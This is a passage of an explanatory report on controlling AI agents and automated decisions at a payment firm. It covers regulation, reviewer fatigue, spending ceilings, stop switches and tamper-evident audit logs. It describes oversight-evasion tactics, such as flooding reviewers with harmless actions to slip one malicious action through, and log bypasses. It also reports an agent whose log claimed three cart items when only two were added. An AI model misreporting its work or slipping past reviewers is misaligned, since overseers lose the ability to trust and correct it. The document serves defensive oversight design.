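The guidance creates no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The example firm is not a bank, so it would probably encounter the guidance only through questions from a bank it worked with.

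The guidance excludes agents, which leaves a gap, though the Federal Reserve says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG reports that the supervisors plan to request information about AI models, including agents. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

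A technical reason for treating agents separately is that their behavior can change between reviews. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that traditional validation assumes a model will behave consistently from one review to the next. A system that keeps retraining on new data breaks that assumption. The argument also applies to the many agents that do not retrain while in use, because a supplier's update or access to a new tool can change what they do.

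The same paper reports that 88% of surveyed finance professionals had no working governance framework for agents, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a LinkedIn poll with self-selected respondents. The paper also reports that, among 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI in regulatory filings, only 24 reported a formal governance policy. This is better evidence, but it covers investment firms, not payment companies, and some firms may have policies they did not report.

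### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act places its most demanding operating requirements on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, regardless of the size of individual transactions. One entry covers systems intended to assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but it excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the example firm's fraud model would not be high-risk under that entry. Payment routing, reconciliation and treasury transfers do not appear in the annex.

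The answer could change if the firm let shoppers pay in instalments and used their payment history to decide who qualified. The firm would then be assessing creditworthiness, even if each loan were only $40. If one system both detected fraud and decided who could borrow, the firm could not safely rely on the fraud exception for the lending decisions. The entry covers only people, so it would not apply to a loan to a limited company.

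According to the Act's preamble, its definition of AI does not include systems that simply carry out rules written by people. The Act therefore would not normally cover the rule that matches a deposit to a sale within $1.

Article 12 of the Act requires only high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. An agent does not become high-risk merely because it makes payments, so the article does not require every payment agent to keep logs.

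The requirement is also not yet in force. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for the systems in Annex III, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law regulates. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Other laws may require a payment firm to keep records before the postponed dates, but Article 12 does not.

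### Advice on agents

The most direct international guidance on payments by agents comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies. On 15 October 2026, it published a final set of 12 practices for using AI. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the practices are voluntary and that firms can adapt them to their size and risks.

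In its June draft, the FSB described controls for agents that carry out financial transactions, including human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, limits on direct access to payment systems and an audit trail of the agent's transactions. It also suggested giving each agent its own identifier and investigating cases in which human reviewers approved everything an agent recommended.

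CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB's final advice on agents now calls on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The FSB also dropped an earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the final version warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and that their actions can change when they receive new tools or prompts.

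Risk-based triggers could work much better than a value limit for small payments. If the example firm required human approval above $50,000, a person would review the average treasury move of $80,000 but none of the $40 payments. An agent could send 2,000 wrong payments of $40, totaling $80,000, without any single payment reaching the limit. A trigger based on the day's total or on repeated payments to a new recipient might catch them, but the firm would have to choose those measures itself.

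In the UK, firms must follow legislation and the FCA's rules. One of those rules, the Consumer Duty, requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing foreseeable harm. It has no minimum transaction value. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance and the Treasury's AI adoption plan of July 2026 do not by themselves create legal duties for firms.

The Consumer Duty also requires firms to monitor whether some groups of customers receive worse outcomes than others. This monitoring can help find repeated declines that would each be too minor under data protection law. But an auditor would first need to establish whether the Duty covers the shoppers, because the example firm's direct customers are the shops.

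### The duties for each kind of work

The table compares the four kinds of work and marks guidance that does not bind firms as "advice".

| Kind of work | Duty that applies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Payment routing | Accurate books, for the fees the firm pays; US model guidance if a bank's router uses statistical estimates (advice) | A poor choice of acquirer that the firm records correctly |
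| Fraud scoring | GDPR Article 22 and UK Articles 22A to 22D, for significant effects on a person; US model guidance for banks' statistical scores (advice) | Most single declines of small purchases; the EU AI Act's high-risk duties also exclude fraud detection |
| Reconciliation | Materiality and accurate books, for companies listed in the US; Regulation E, when a consumer reports an error in a bank account | Insignificant errors from routine processes; under Regulation E, errors in shops' accounts and errors that nobody reports |
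| Treasury work | Materiality and accurate books, for companies listed in the US; FSB practices if an agent moves the money (advice) | A correctly recorded move that exceeds the firm's own limit; US model guidance also excludes agents |

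## What human reviewers can check before money moves

The example firm makes 2,000,000 fraud decisions a month. Spending 30 seconds on each one would take 16,667 hours, which would require about 104 reviewers working 160 hours a month. In 30 seconds a reviewer can look at the amount, the country and the shopper's recent purchases, but does not have time to phone anyone.

Reviewers can cover treasury moves much more easily than fraud decisions. Spending ten minutes on each of the month's 1,000 moves would take 167 hours, about one full-time job. Each set of actions totals about $80 million, but carefully reviewing the treasury moves would take about a hundredth as much time as glancing at every fraud decision.

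Refunds, payouts to shops, account freezes and treasury moves can often wait an hour or more, so human approval suits them better than it suits checkout payments, where the shopper will not wait for a review.

### Why more approvals can make payments less safe

Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects decades of research on this bias to AI agents. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

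A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each payment decision gets through 960 in an eight-hour day. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, the reviewer will see about one error a day, and someone who approved every payment without checking would be right 99.9% of the time.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this problem for coding agents, which edit files and run commands. Turan labelled 125 actions as safe, in need of approval or dangerous enough to block. Most were deliberately hard to judge. Software scored the risk of each action and sent those above a cut-off to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, after which its catch rate fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

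| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Share of actions reviewed at the safest setting | Dangerous actions missed at that setting | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything to the reviewer was worse than sending about two-thirds. The reviewer was simulated, though, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption about fatigue. The simulation shows that extra approvals can do harm if people tire in this way, but a payment firm cannot use it to work out how many approvals are too many.

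An attacker could exploit the same weakness. Turan simulated one malicious action hidden among harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26% of them, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. A thief might likewise hide one false payout request among dozens of ordinary ones.

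A firm also has to decide what counts as risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model labeled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious one. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these roles did, but if a firm doesn't write down its risk tolerance, it should expect each reviewer to apply their own.

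Turan excludes banking fraud from the argument because a bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent and can then use whichever was more accurate, the person or the software. That is reasonable for fraud that got through, since the cardholder will usually report it. It works less well for declined payments, because no later fraud report can show whether the decision was right.

### What reviewers miss when they do look

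In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent used a web browser to run errands and answer questions, and none of the tasks involved financial records.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent while it worked on several tasks at once. One task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets for a family. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart, and believed it. The cart showed that it had added only two. A finance reviewer who reads only an agent's account of a reconciliation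 could make the same mistake.

The second study compared three types of summary of an agent's finished work. Participants recognized the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a cited explanation and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each type was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process had looked reasonable.

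The third study compared a new display, built around the checklist, with the ordinary one. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but with 12 participants that difference is too small to mean much. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6 with the ordinary one). A tidier approval screen could therefore make a finance team more confident without making it much more accurate.

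Participants in the third study took nearly four minutes per answer. At that pace, the example firm would need about 770 reviewers for its fraud decisions, rather than the 104 it would need at 30 seconds each. Judging a fraud score may be quicker than checking a web search, but a firm planning on 30 seconds should test whether reviewers can find errors that fast.

### How much review a target needs

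A firm can instead let software accept the cases it is surest of and send the rest to people. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Sixteen AI systems answered each question and stated their confidence. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence cut-off for each system, then tested that cut-off on the other half.

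They calculate the reliability of people and software together as:

reliability = (share accepted automatically × accuracy on those cases) + (share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy)

Two of the systems were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. The second probably needed fewer reviews because its stated confidence was a better indicator of its mistakes. If the same percentages applied to the example firm's 2,000,000 decisions, the difference would be 192,000 reviews a month, or the work of ten full-time reviewers at 30 seconds per review.

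Those percentages come from clinical work and will not carry over to payments. The 76% target was also modest, since it leaves almost a quarter of cases wrong. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, but didn't measure it. If so, no cut-off could bring the combined system above 90% accuracy, because the answers it accepted automatically were less than 90% accurate.

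Under the formula, human review may not reduce errors at a payment firm whose software is already accurate. Suppose the example firm's fraud model makes 2,000 errors a month and the firm sends the 20,000 least certain decisions to people. Even if all 2,000 errors were in that group, reviewers who were right 90% of the time would still leave 2,000 errors. Review would help if the firm could narrow the group to 5,000 decisions containing 1,000 errors, because the same reviewers would leave only 500. Before adding approvals, the firm needs to know how accurate its reviewers are and how well it can pick out the doubtful cases.

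### Which actions should wait for a person

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) advises letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. It recommends keeping human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, new or taken with low confidence. The report is guidance for the Australian government and includes no test of reviewers.

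The amount is the easiest criterion to apply when deciding which payments need human approval, but it can mislead by itself. Staff can probably send back an $80,000 transfer between two of the firm's own accounts the same day, while a $5,000 payment to an outsider may be impossible to recover. The firm might reasonably require approval for the $5,000 payment and allow the $80,000 transfer without it.

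Before an agent sends a payment, the firm should check whether it could recover the money. Engineers can restore an agent to an earlier state, but this does not bring back money it has already sent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, warn that a restored agent can even send the same payment again. Conventional software prevents repeats by attaching a key to each request, so that the payment system can detect a duplicate. A restored agent writes the request afresh, and the new version may not match the old key.

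New kinds of action deserve attention because past results are a poor guide to them. Examples are the first payment to a supplier, an agent's first use of a new tool and the first decisions after a software release. The bad release described earlier wrongly declined 5% of the month's payments, so about ten of its first 200 decisions would have been wrong. A person could look at all 200 in 100 minutes, and ten strange refusals might be enough to prompt a closer look.

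Checking changes to payees' bank details may be the best use of a reviewer's time. If someone changes the bank account that receives a shop's takings, every later payout goes to the new account. A shop with 1,000 sales a month at $40 each would have $40,000 a month redirected. A reviewer can protect all those payouts with one call to the shop, using a number the firm already holds. If 200 shops changed their details each month, a 15-minute call to each would take 50 hours.

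### Limits on running totals

A threshold for single actions doesn't catch many small actions that each fall below it. Aldridge and Krawciw propose two ceilings for agents that deal with customers, for example by issuing refunds or changing credit limits. Any single action above the first ceiling goes to a human approver. The second ceiling applies to the agent's total over a rolling period, and an agent that exceeds it can't act alone until someone has reviewed what happened.

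The paper also recommends that firms watch the total across agents that use the same underlying model, because one supplier update could change all of them at once. It recommends that people outside the team that builds an agent help set its ceilings, and that an agent acting without a person in the loop have a lower ceiling than one that only drafts actions. The proposal directly concerns finance, but the paper reports no test of the ceilings.

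Suppose the example firm lets agents issue refunds of up to $500 each, and a fault produces 300 wrong refunds of $40 within an hour. They total $12,000, though each is far below the $500 limit. The table applies four further limits: $400 a day to any one card, $4,000 a day from any one shop, $5,000 an hour for any one agent and $10,000 an hour for all agents together. It assumes that no correct refunds have already counted toward these limits.

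| Where the wrong refunds go | Limit that stops them | Paid out before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one card | Card | $400 |
| One agent, one shop, 300 cards | Shop | $4,000 |
| One agent, 300 shops, 300 cards | Agent | $5,000 |
| Ten agents, 300 shops, 300 cards | All agents together | $10,000 |

The proposal by Aldridge and Krawciw covers only the limits in the last two rows. Limits on each payee (here, the card) and each customer (the shop) stop concentrated patterns sooner. But without the last two limits, refunds spread thinly over many shops would go through.

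The dollar amount is the wrong way to decide whether some actions need review. Twenty wrong declines of one shopper total only $800. A firm could count declines per shopper and send the third in a month to a human reviewer, which would help catch a faulty model that keeps declining the same people.

A slow fault can stay under all four limits. If agents wrongly refund $200 an hour, each time to a different card and a different shop, the firm loses $144,000 in a 30-day month. The firm could add monthly limits, but it would probably have to find this kind of error by checking refunds afterwards.

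### Stop switches

A stop switch removes software's ability to act, for example by cutting its access to the payment system. A limit on totals protects the firm only if it triggers such a switch or alerts someone who can use one in time.

The established precedent is the SEC's market access rule for securities brokers, Rule 15c3-5. Knight Capital's loss shows why a limit needs an automatic stop, and a payment firm could add one voluntarily.

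A switch can also respond to doubt about a single decision. According to Aldridge and Krawciw, a language model's stated confidence is a poor trigger because it is often unreliable and thieves can exploit a score they can see or infer. A thief can send many slightly different payments and learn from the refusals which ones get through. They suggest using a signal from inside the model that outsiders never see, such as how much a payment differs from those the firm used to validate the model. When the signal crosses a set level, the switch would hold the payment for a person to review. They reject automatic refusal because it would hurt honest customers, and automatic approval because it would defeat the purpose of the switch.

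This design is also untested, and it suits some payments better than others. A shop can wait for a payout while someone reviews it, but a shopper whose $40 purchase is on hold may leave.

Reviewers also need the power to stop automated actions already under way, because someone who can only approve or reject the next payment can do little about the previous 500. Reid and colleagues say reviewers should be able to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to its tools and roll back actions that have not yet taken effect.

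### What the limits cost

Every limit delays some legitimate payments. If a shop recalls a faulty product and owes 500 buyers $40 each, the $4,000 daily limit stops the refunds after the first 100, and the other 400 buyers have to wait. A reviewer could confirm the recall and approve the remaining refunds together, but only if the system allows batch approval.

The example firm handles about 2,800 payments an hour, worth roughly $111,000 in total, so a false alarm that halted all payments for an hour would delay that full amount. A false alarm would do far less damage if the switch stopped only refunds, or only one agent.

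Queues can build up even when staffing looks nearly right. If 1,000 actions a day reach a reviewer who can handle 960, the backlog after 20 working days is 800, and a new action waits most of a day for review. The reviewer may respond by reading faster. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. Above that load, the firm should slow the process, pause less important agents or add staff.

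Firms may underestimate these costs. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that a fraud loss appears at once as a dollar figure, while the cost of refusing an honest customer is spread out, arrives later and often isn't counted. The same is likely true of the cost of delaying a payment. A firm that records how many held payments were legitimate, and how long each one waited, can at least compare the cost of those delays with the losses its limits prevent.

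### Whether to keep human approval

The main argument for human approval is that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before release therefore cannot cover every failure, and that checking only the final output misses some errors, so people need to supervise agents while they work. A reviewer may also know things that no rule covers, such as that a supplier closed last month. When a person has approved a payment, an auditor can ask that person about it.

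The argument against requiring human approval is that it may protect the firm only on paper. If a reviewer clicks "approve" 960 times a day, the control will appear in the records to have worked every time, and an auditor who checks only that each payment has an approval will find no deviations. The firm may then drop other checks because it believes a person is reviewing the payments.

Long use of automation can also erode the skills that reviewers need. Mitchell and colleagues trace this point to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to support reviewers with better displays, training and rotation of duties rather than remove them.

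Human approval seems worth keeping for a small number of actions that are large, new or hard to undo, provided that reviewers have time to investigate them. Approving every small payment is much harder to defend. But the evidence is thin, because none of the studies observed people approving real payments.

A firm can test its own reviewers by planting known errors in the approval queue and counting how many they catch, as Reid and colleagues suggest. The example firm could insert 50 faulty payments each month, set up so that approving them would move no money. If reviewers stopped 30, the catch rate would be 60%. Giving similar cases to reviewers with plenty of time would help show whether the misses came from workload or from a lack of knowledge.

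Reid and colleagues also recommend leaving some decisions entirely to people so that they keep using their skills. At the example firm, reviewers could decide 500 doubtful payouts a month without seeing the software's answer, which would take about 42 hours at five minutes each.

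## Keeping a complete record that shows later changes

Reviewers see only a small share of a payment firm's automated decisions. To check any other decision, an auditor has to work from the records the firm's systems made at the time. Those records need enough detail to reconstruct the decision, and the auditor needs a way to tell whether anyone has changed them or left some out.

### What to record about one declined payment

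Suppose that in March the example firm declined the $40 payment with the fraud score of 0.93, and the shopper complains in September. The table lists what the auditor would need to reconstruct the decision.

| Item | Example | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Case number and time | Payment 70412, 3 March, 14:03:07 | To find other records of the same payment |
| Inputs | $40, card issued in Spain, 11 minutes since the last purchase | To calculate the score again |
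| Model and software versions | Fraud model 6.2, release 118 | To find other declines from the same release |
| Rule version | Decline above 0.90 | The firm may have moved the cut-off since |
| Limit in force | A person reviews a shopper's third decline in a month; this was the first | To see whether a person should have reviewed it |
| Outcome | Declined, score above cut-off | To compare with what the rule required |
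| Confirmation from the checkout system | Refusal sent to the shop at 14:03:08 | To check that the decision took effect |

The firm has to save the input values themselves, because looking them up in September may give different values. Someone may have corrected the shopper's country or merged two accounts by then. With the saved values and a copy of the March model, the auditor can rerun the calculation and should get 0.93.

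If an AI agent handles the complaint, the firm also needs to record which language model the agent used, the version of its prompt (its written instructions) and every tool call (each request it sent to another system and the reply it received). A second run may take different steps, so the auditor cannot recover a missing reply by running the agent again.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for agents' records. Each entry shows the agent's version, the outcome, and whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. When a policy check blocks an agent's decision, the software must write the entry before the action could have run. An entry written afterwards could describe the check accurately but could not prove that the check came first.

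A payment firm using this format would have to define its terms carefully. The outcome "denied" means a check blocked the agent's own action. A fraud decline is more naturally recorded as a "reject" decision that the software completed, so its outcome would be "success". An auditor who searched for "denied" entries to find declined payments could miss nearly all of them.

### One case number across systems

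The declined payment leaves records in the shop's checkout, the firm's fraud software and the agent that handled the complaint. If each system uses its own reference number, the auditor may have every record and still be unable to tell which ones belong together. The usual remedy is a shared case number that each system copies into its own records.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a US consumer credit business that started without a complete record. To verify applicants' identities, it used a coordinating agent that called on other agents to check documents, fetch credit-bureau data and look up the policies that applied. The tools logged their calls in enough detail for debugging, but the logs did not include the case number from the firm's main records, so an auditor who started from a rejected application could not reliably find the checks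 behind the rejection.

The team then added the case number to every tool call and logged it with each reply. This let internal auditors reconstruct all the tool calls in a case from its number alone. But the team had to change, retest and revalidate every existing tool, and concluded that firms should build case numbers into their tools from the start.

An example from the same business shows why the record should include policy versions. Its compliance staff had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the new policy was still waiting for sign-off, so the agent kept applying the old one. Internal auditors found the problem, which monitoring had missed. If each case record includes the policy version, an auditor can list everyone who went through the unnecessary check.

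The case study is a consulting firm's account of a deployment whose records are confidential, so outsiders cannot check it. The process the agents replaced handled about 100 cases a day. The case study gives no evidence about the example firm's volume of about 67,000 fraud decisions a day.

Guda and colleagues also number the events within each case, so a missing event leaves a gap in the sequence. Their software logs a tool call before it runs and again when it finishes. If the system crashes in between, the first entry has no matching second entry. At a payment firm, an auditor should check these unmatched entries early, because money may have left without a confirmation.

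Some actions do not belong to a single payment. An $80,000 treasury move might combine the receipts from 2,000 payments, so it needs its own case number and a link to the batches it drew on. If a bank refuses to carry the firm's case number in its systems, the firm can store the bank's reference next to its own.

### How a hash chain reveals a change

Suppose the model gave an honest shopper a score of 0.83, but a fault made the software decline the payment. To hide the fault, an employee changes the recorded score to 0.93. A tamper-evident log lets others detect later changes like this one, as well as deletions. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from an open-source foundation for financial firms, distinguishes tamper evidence from tamper resistance, which only makes records harder to alter.

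The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces a 32-byte hash. The same record always gives the same hash, but changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash chain combines each record with the hash before it:

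h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is the hash function, and h(i) is the hash that the software stores with record i. The calculation has three steps:

1. The software combines an agreed starting value, h(0), with the first record and hashes them to get h(1).
2. It combines h(1) with the second record to get h(2), and continues in the same way to the end of the log.
3. To check the log, the auditor repeats the calculation and compares the results with the stored hashes.

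If someone changes record 500, h(500) no longer matches. Correcting h(500) makes h(501) wrong, and so on through the rest of the log.

The chain is not enough by itself, because an employee who can edit record 500 may also be able to recalculate every later hash. For 2,000,000 short records, this would take an ordinary computer a few minutes at most. The new chain would be consistent and would contain the false score. To detect this, the firm has to send its latest hash regularly to someone it does not control, such as the external auditor. The employee cannot change that copy, and the recalculated chain will not match it.

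The firm also has to decide how often to send the hash. If it sends it every hour, someone can still alter the latest hour's records without detection, about 2,800 fraud decisions at the example firm. Sharif's format lets a firm add a timestamp from an outside authority, which can show that a record existed by a certain time.

The March version of Sharif's format specifies a separate chain for each agent session and does not link a session's first record to the previous session. Deleting a whole session would therefore leave every other chain intact. A firm using the format would need a protected list of sessions or a single log that covers them all.

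### Proving that one record is in the log

To check one record against a chain's final hash, an auditor must work through every later record. For a payment early in the month, the auditor would need nearly the whole log, including other shoppers' details.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With eight records, the software hashes each one, then combines the eight hashes into four, the four into two, and the two into a single hash called the root. The firm sends the root to the auditor.

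To prove later that record 3 is in the log, the firm gives the auditor the record and three hashes, called an inclusion proof: one for record 4, one for records 1 and 2 together, and one for records 5 to 8 together. The auditor hashes record 3 and combines the result with the three hashes one at a time, in that order. If the final result equals the root, record 3 was in the log in exactly this form when the firm sent the root.

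Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2^21 is 2,097,152, the proof for a log of 2,000,000 records needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes with SHA-256. For all the example firm's actions in a year, about 72 million records, the proof would need at most 27 hashes, or 864 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains every older record, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the auditor holds the root for records 1 to 4, and the log has since grown to eight records. The firm supplies the combined hash for records 5 to 8. The auditor combines it with the old root and should get the new root. If someone has altered any of the first four records, the auditor's result will not match the new root. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof grows slowly as the log grows.

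Crosby and Wallach developed this approach for growing logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They estimated that proving one event is in a log of 80 million could require 800 MB of data with a hash chain, but only 3 KB with their tree. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same kind of tree and has recorded billions of entries. The method therefore works at far larger volumes than the example firm's, though website certificates are public and payment records are not.

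A dishonest firm could still keep two logs and show them to different auditors. Each log would pass its own checks. Auditors and supervisors can catch this by comparing the roots they have received.

### False entries and missing ones

A hash protects whatever the software wrote, whether or not it was true. If a bug makes the fraud software record a cut-off of 0.90 when it actually used 0.80, the false entry will pass every test described so far. The agent's log that showed three items in a shopping cart that held two would also have passed.

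The auditor needs confirmation from the system that carried out the action. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a design in which the user's system, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records and link them with shared identifiers. An earlier version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), specifies that the service records the request it received, not the agent's report of it. If the agent's record shows a $40 refund and the payment system's record shows $400, the auditor knows something went wrong. The comparison is much less useful if both systems copied the amount from the same faulty source.

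Missing entries are harder to find. Guda and colleagues prove that their automated check passes a case only if its records meet five conditions, such as the agent having used permitted tools and current policies. The proof assumes that every tool call goes through the software that writes the log. A script that contacts the bank directly leaves no entry and no gap in the numbering, so the check can pass a case that broke the rules. They consider this the main way the guarantee fails in practice. They also acknowledge that a complete record may describe a wrong decision.

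### Testing whether the log is complete

To test for actions missing from the firm's log, the auditor starts with records that someone else keeps and checks that each item appears there. Starting from the log would not work, because an auditor cannot select an entry that does not exist.

Suppose the example firm's log contains 1,940,000 approved payments for the month. The acquirers' settlement files, which list the payments they have paid out, contain 1,940,120, or 120 more. Matching the payments individually might reveal 200 settled payments with no log entry and 80 logged approvals that shops cancelled before settlement. Comparing only the totals would have hidden 80 of the missing entries. The auditor also has to allow for payments approved near the end of one month and settled in the next.

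The 200 payments may well have a common cause. If they all came from one script that bypassed the log, the auditor should ask what else the script can do and who can run it.

The $40 decline would never appear in a settlement file, because no money moved. The auditor could look for it in the shops' own records of payment attempts. Each kind of action needs a different comparison:

| Action | Records to compare with the log | What the comparison can miss |
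|---|---|---|
| Approved payment | Acquirers' settlement files | Approvals that shops cancelled before settlement |
| Declined payment | Shops' records of payment attempts | Attempts at shops that keep no such records |
| Reconciliation match | Entries in the accounting ledger | Matches that posted no entry |
| Treasury move | Bank statements | Transfers that the bank rejected |

Reconciliation is the weakest of the four because the firm controls both the ledger and the log. For the other three, the auditor should get the records directly from the bank, acquirer or shop, since the firm could edit a copy before passing it on.

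### Current proposals and their status

The two proposed designs for agents' records are Internet-Drafts, documents that circulate through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Individuals submitted both, and neither is a standard. A draft lasts six months at most unless someone updates it, and the IETF says drafts should be cited only as work in progress.

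| Proposal | What it specifies | Who could detect a change | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | Fields for each entry and a hash chain | Anyone with the records and an outside copy of a hash | Individual draft, expires 19 February 2027 |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Separate records from the user, agent and service | Anyone who can read an independent log of the records | Individual draft, expires 11 March 2027 |
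| FINOS | Four tiers of detail, chosen by risk | An outside auditor, at the highest tier | Voluntary guidance |
| Kurz and Magg | Hashes of records on a ledger with restricted access | Internal control staff and supervisors | Theoretical design |

Kühlewind also asked the IETF for a session on auditing agents, often a step towards a working group. According to the request's history, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, the IETF declined it on 6 July 2026. The drafts may still develop, but a firm that adopts either format now should expect it to change. Sharif's August version gives 2 August 2026 as the start date of the EU AI Act's logging duty, although lawmakers had already postponed it.

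Other drafts differ on who should keep the log. Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, argues that an independent party should keep it because operators can alter the logs they control. Another IETF draft, AGTP-LOG, has the log's operator sign each entry so that an agent cannot forge its own history. That would stop a faulty or hijacked agent from rewriting the log, but not a dishonest firm that runs the log itself.

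FINOS's lowest logging tier keeps little more than basic security logs and is meant for low-stakes work where a data leak would do more harm than a missing record. The second tier records inputs, tool calls and outcomes in enough detail for engineers to reproduce a problem. The third also requires the agent to write out its reasoning before each tool call. The highest tier adds tamper evidence, fuller context and live monitoring, and FINOS recommends it for high-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems.

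This order does not suit small payments very well. Hashing a record takes few resources, but written reasoning takes many and may be incomplete, since some suppliers hide part of their models' reasoning. A statistical fraud model produces no written reasoning at all. The example firm would probably do better to record inputs, tool calls and outcomes for every action and make those records tamper-evident, without waiting to meet the rest of the highest tier.

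*Compliant AI Infrastructure for Regulated Finance* (Kurz and Magg, 2025) proposes a distributed ledger for financial firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Several parties can hold copies of this record, but only approved parties can write to it. Each entry points to earlier ones. The ledger holds hashes, times and signatures, while the underlying files stay in the firm's own storage. The proposed software would also block an action when required evidence was missing, and record the reason.

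A shared ledger could make it harder for a firm to alter its past records, provided that other parties hold copies. If the firm runs every copy, the ledger gives an auditor little more than a Merkle tree would. Regularly sending the tree's root to an outsider would be simpler than a shared ledger and would probably give most of the same protection.

None of the four proposals reports a test at high volume. Kurz and Magg call their work deliberately theoretical and argue that a small prototype could give misleading results. The public code from Guda and colleagues runs only on synthetic data. A payment firm would therefore have to run its own trial, for example by replaying a busy day's actions and counting late or missing entries.

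### Storage, privacy and deletion

Storage is unlikely to be the main expense. If each of the example firm's 6,001,000 monthly actions needs a 2 KB record, the log grows by about 12 GB a month. At 64 KB per record, the most Sharif recommends, it grows by about 384 GB a month. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, then after seven years the smaller log would cost about $20 a month and the larger one about $645. An agent may need several records per action, but even ten times these amounts would be small for a firm that handles $80 million a month.

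Changing the tools is likely to cost more, as it did for the credit business. Written reasoning is also likely to cost more, because firms pay for the text that a language model produces. If an agent wrote 100 words about each of 2,000,000 fraud decisions a month, it would produce 200 million words a month, and hardly anyone would read them.

A detailed log also creates a privacy risk, because it gathers people's purchases in one place. Sharif's format protects shoppers by storing hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the originals. An auditor can use a hash to confirm an input that someone else supplies but cannot recover the input from it, so the firm still has to keep the originals somewhere, with tighter access.

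Hashes can also reveal information. A purchase of up to $1,000 has only 100,000 possible amounts, so anyone could hash them all and find the one that matches. If a card number always produces the same hash, an outsider could follow the card from shop to shop without knowing its number. A firm can prevent both by adding a secret random value, called a salt, to each item before hashing it. Kurz and Magg list salting among the methods that still need evaluation for their ledger, because hashes and times together may identify someone.

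How long a firm should keep the log depends partly on the law. The EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for firms that use high-risk systems, though it does not class fraud detection as high-risk. Accounting and anti-money-laundering rules often require longer. Six months would also be too short to investigate many long-running faults. Wells Fargo's mortgage error lasted more than five years, so an auditor with six months of records could not have identified most of the borrowers it affected.

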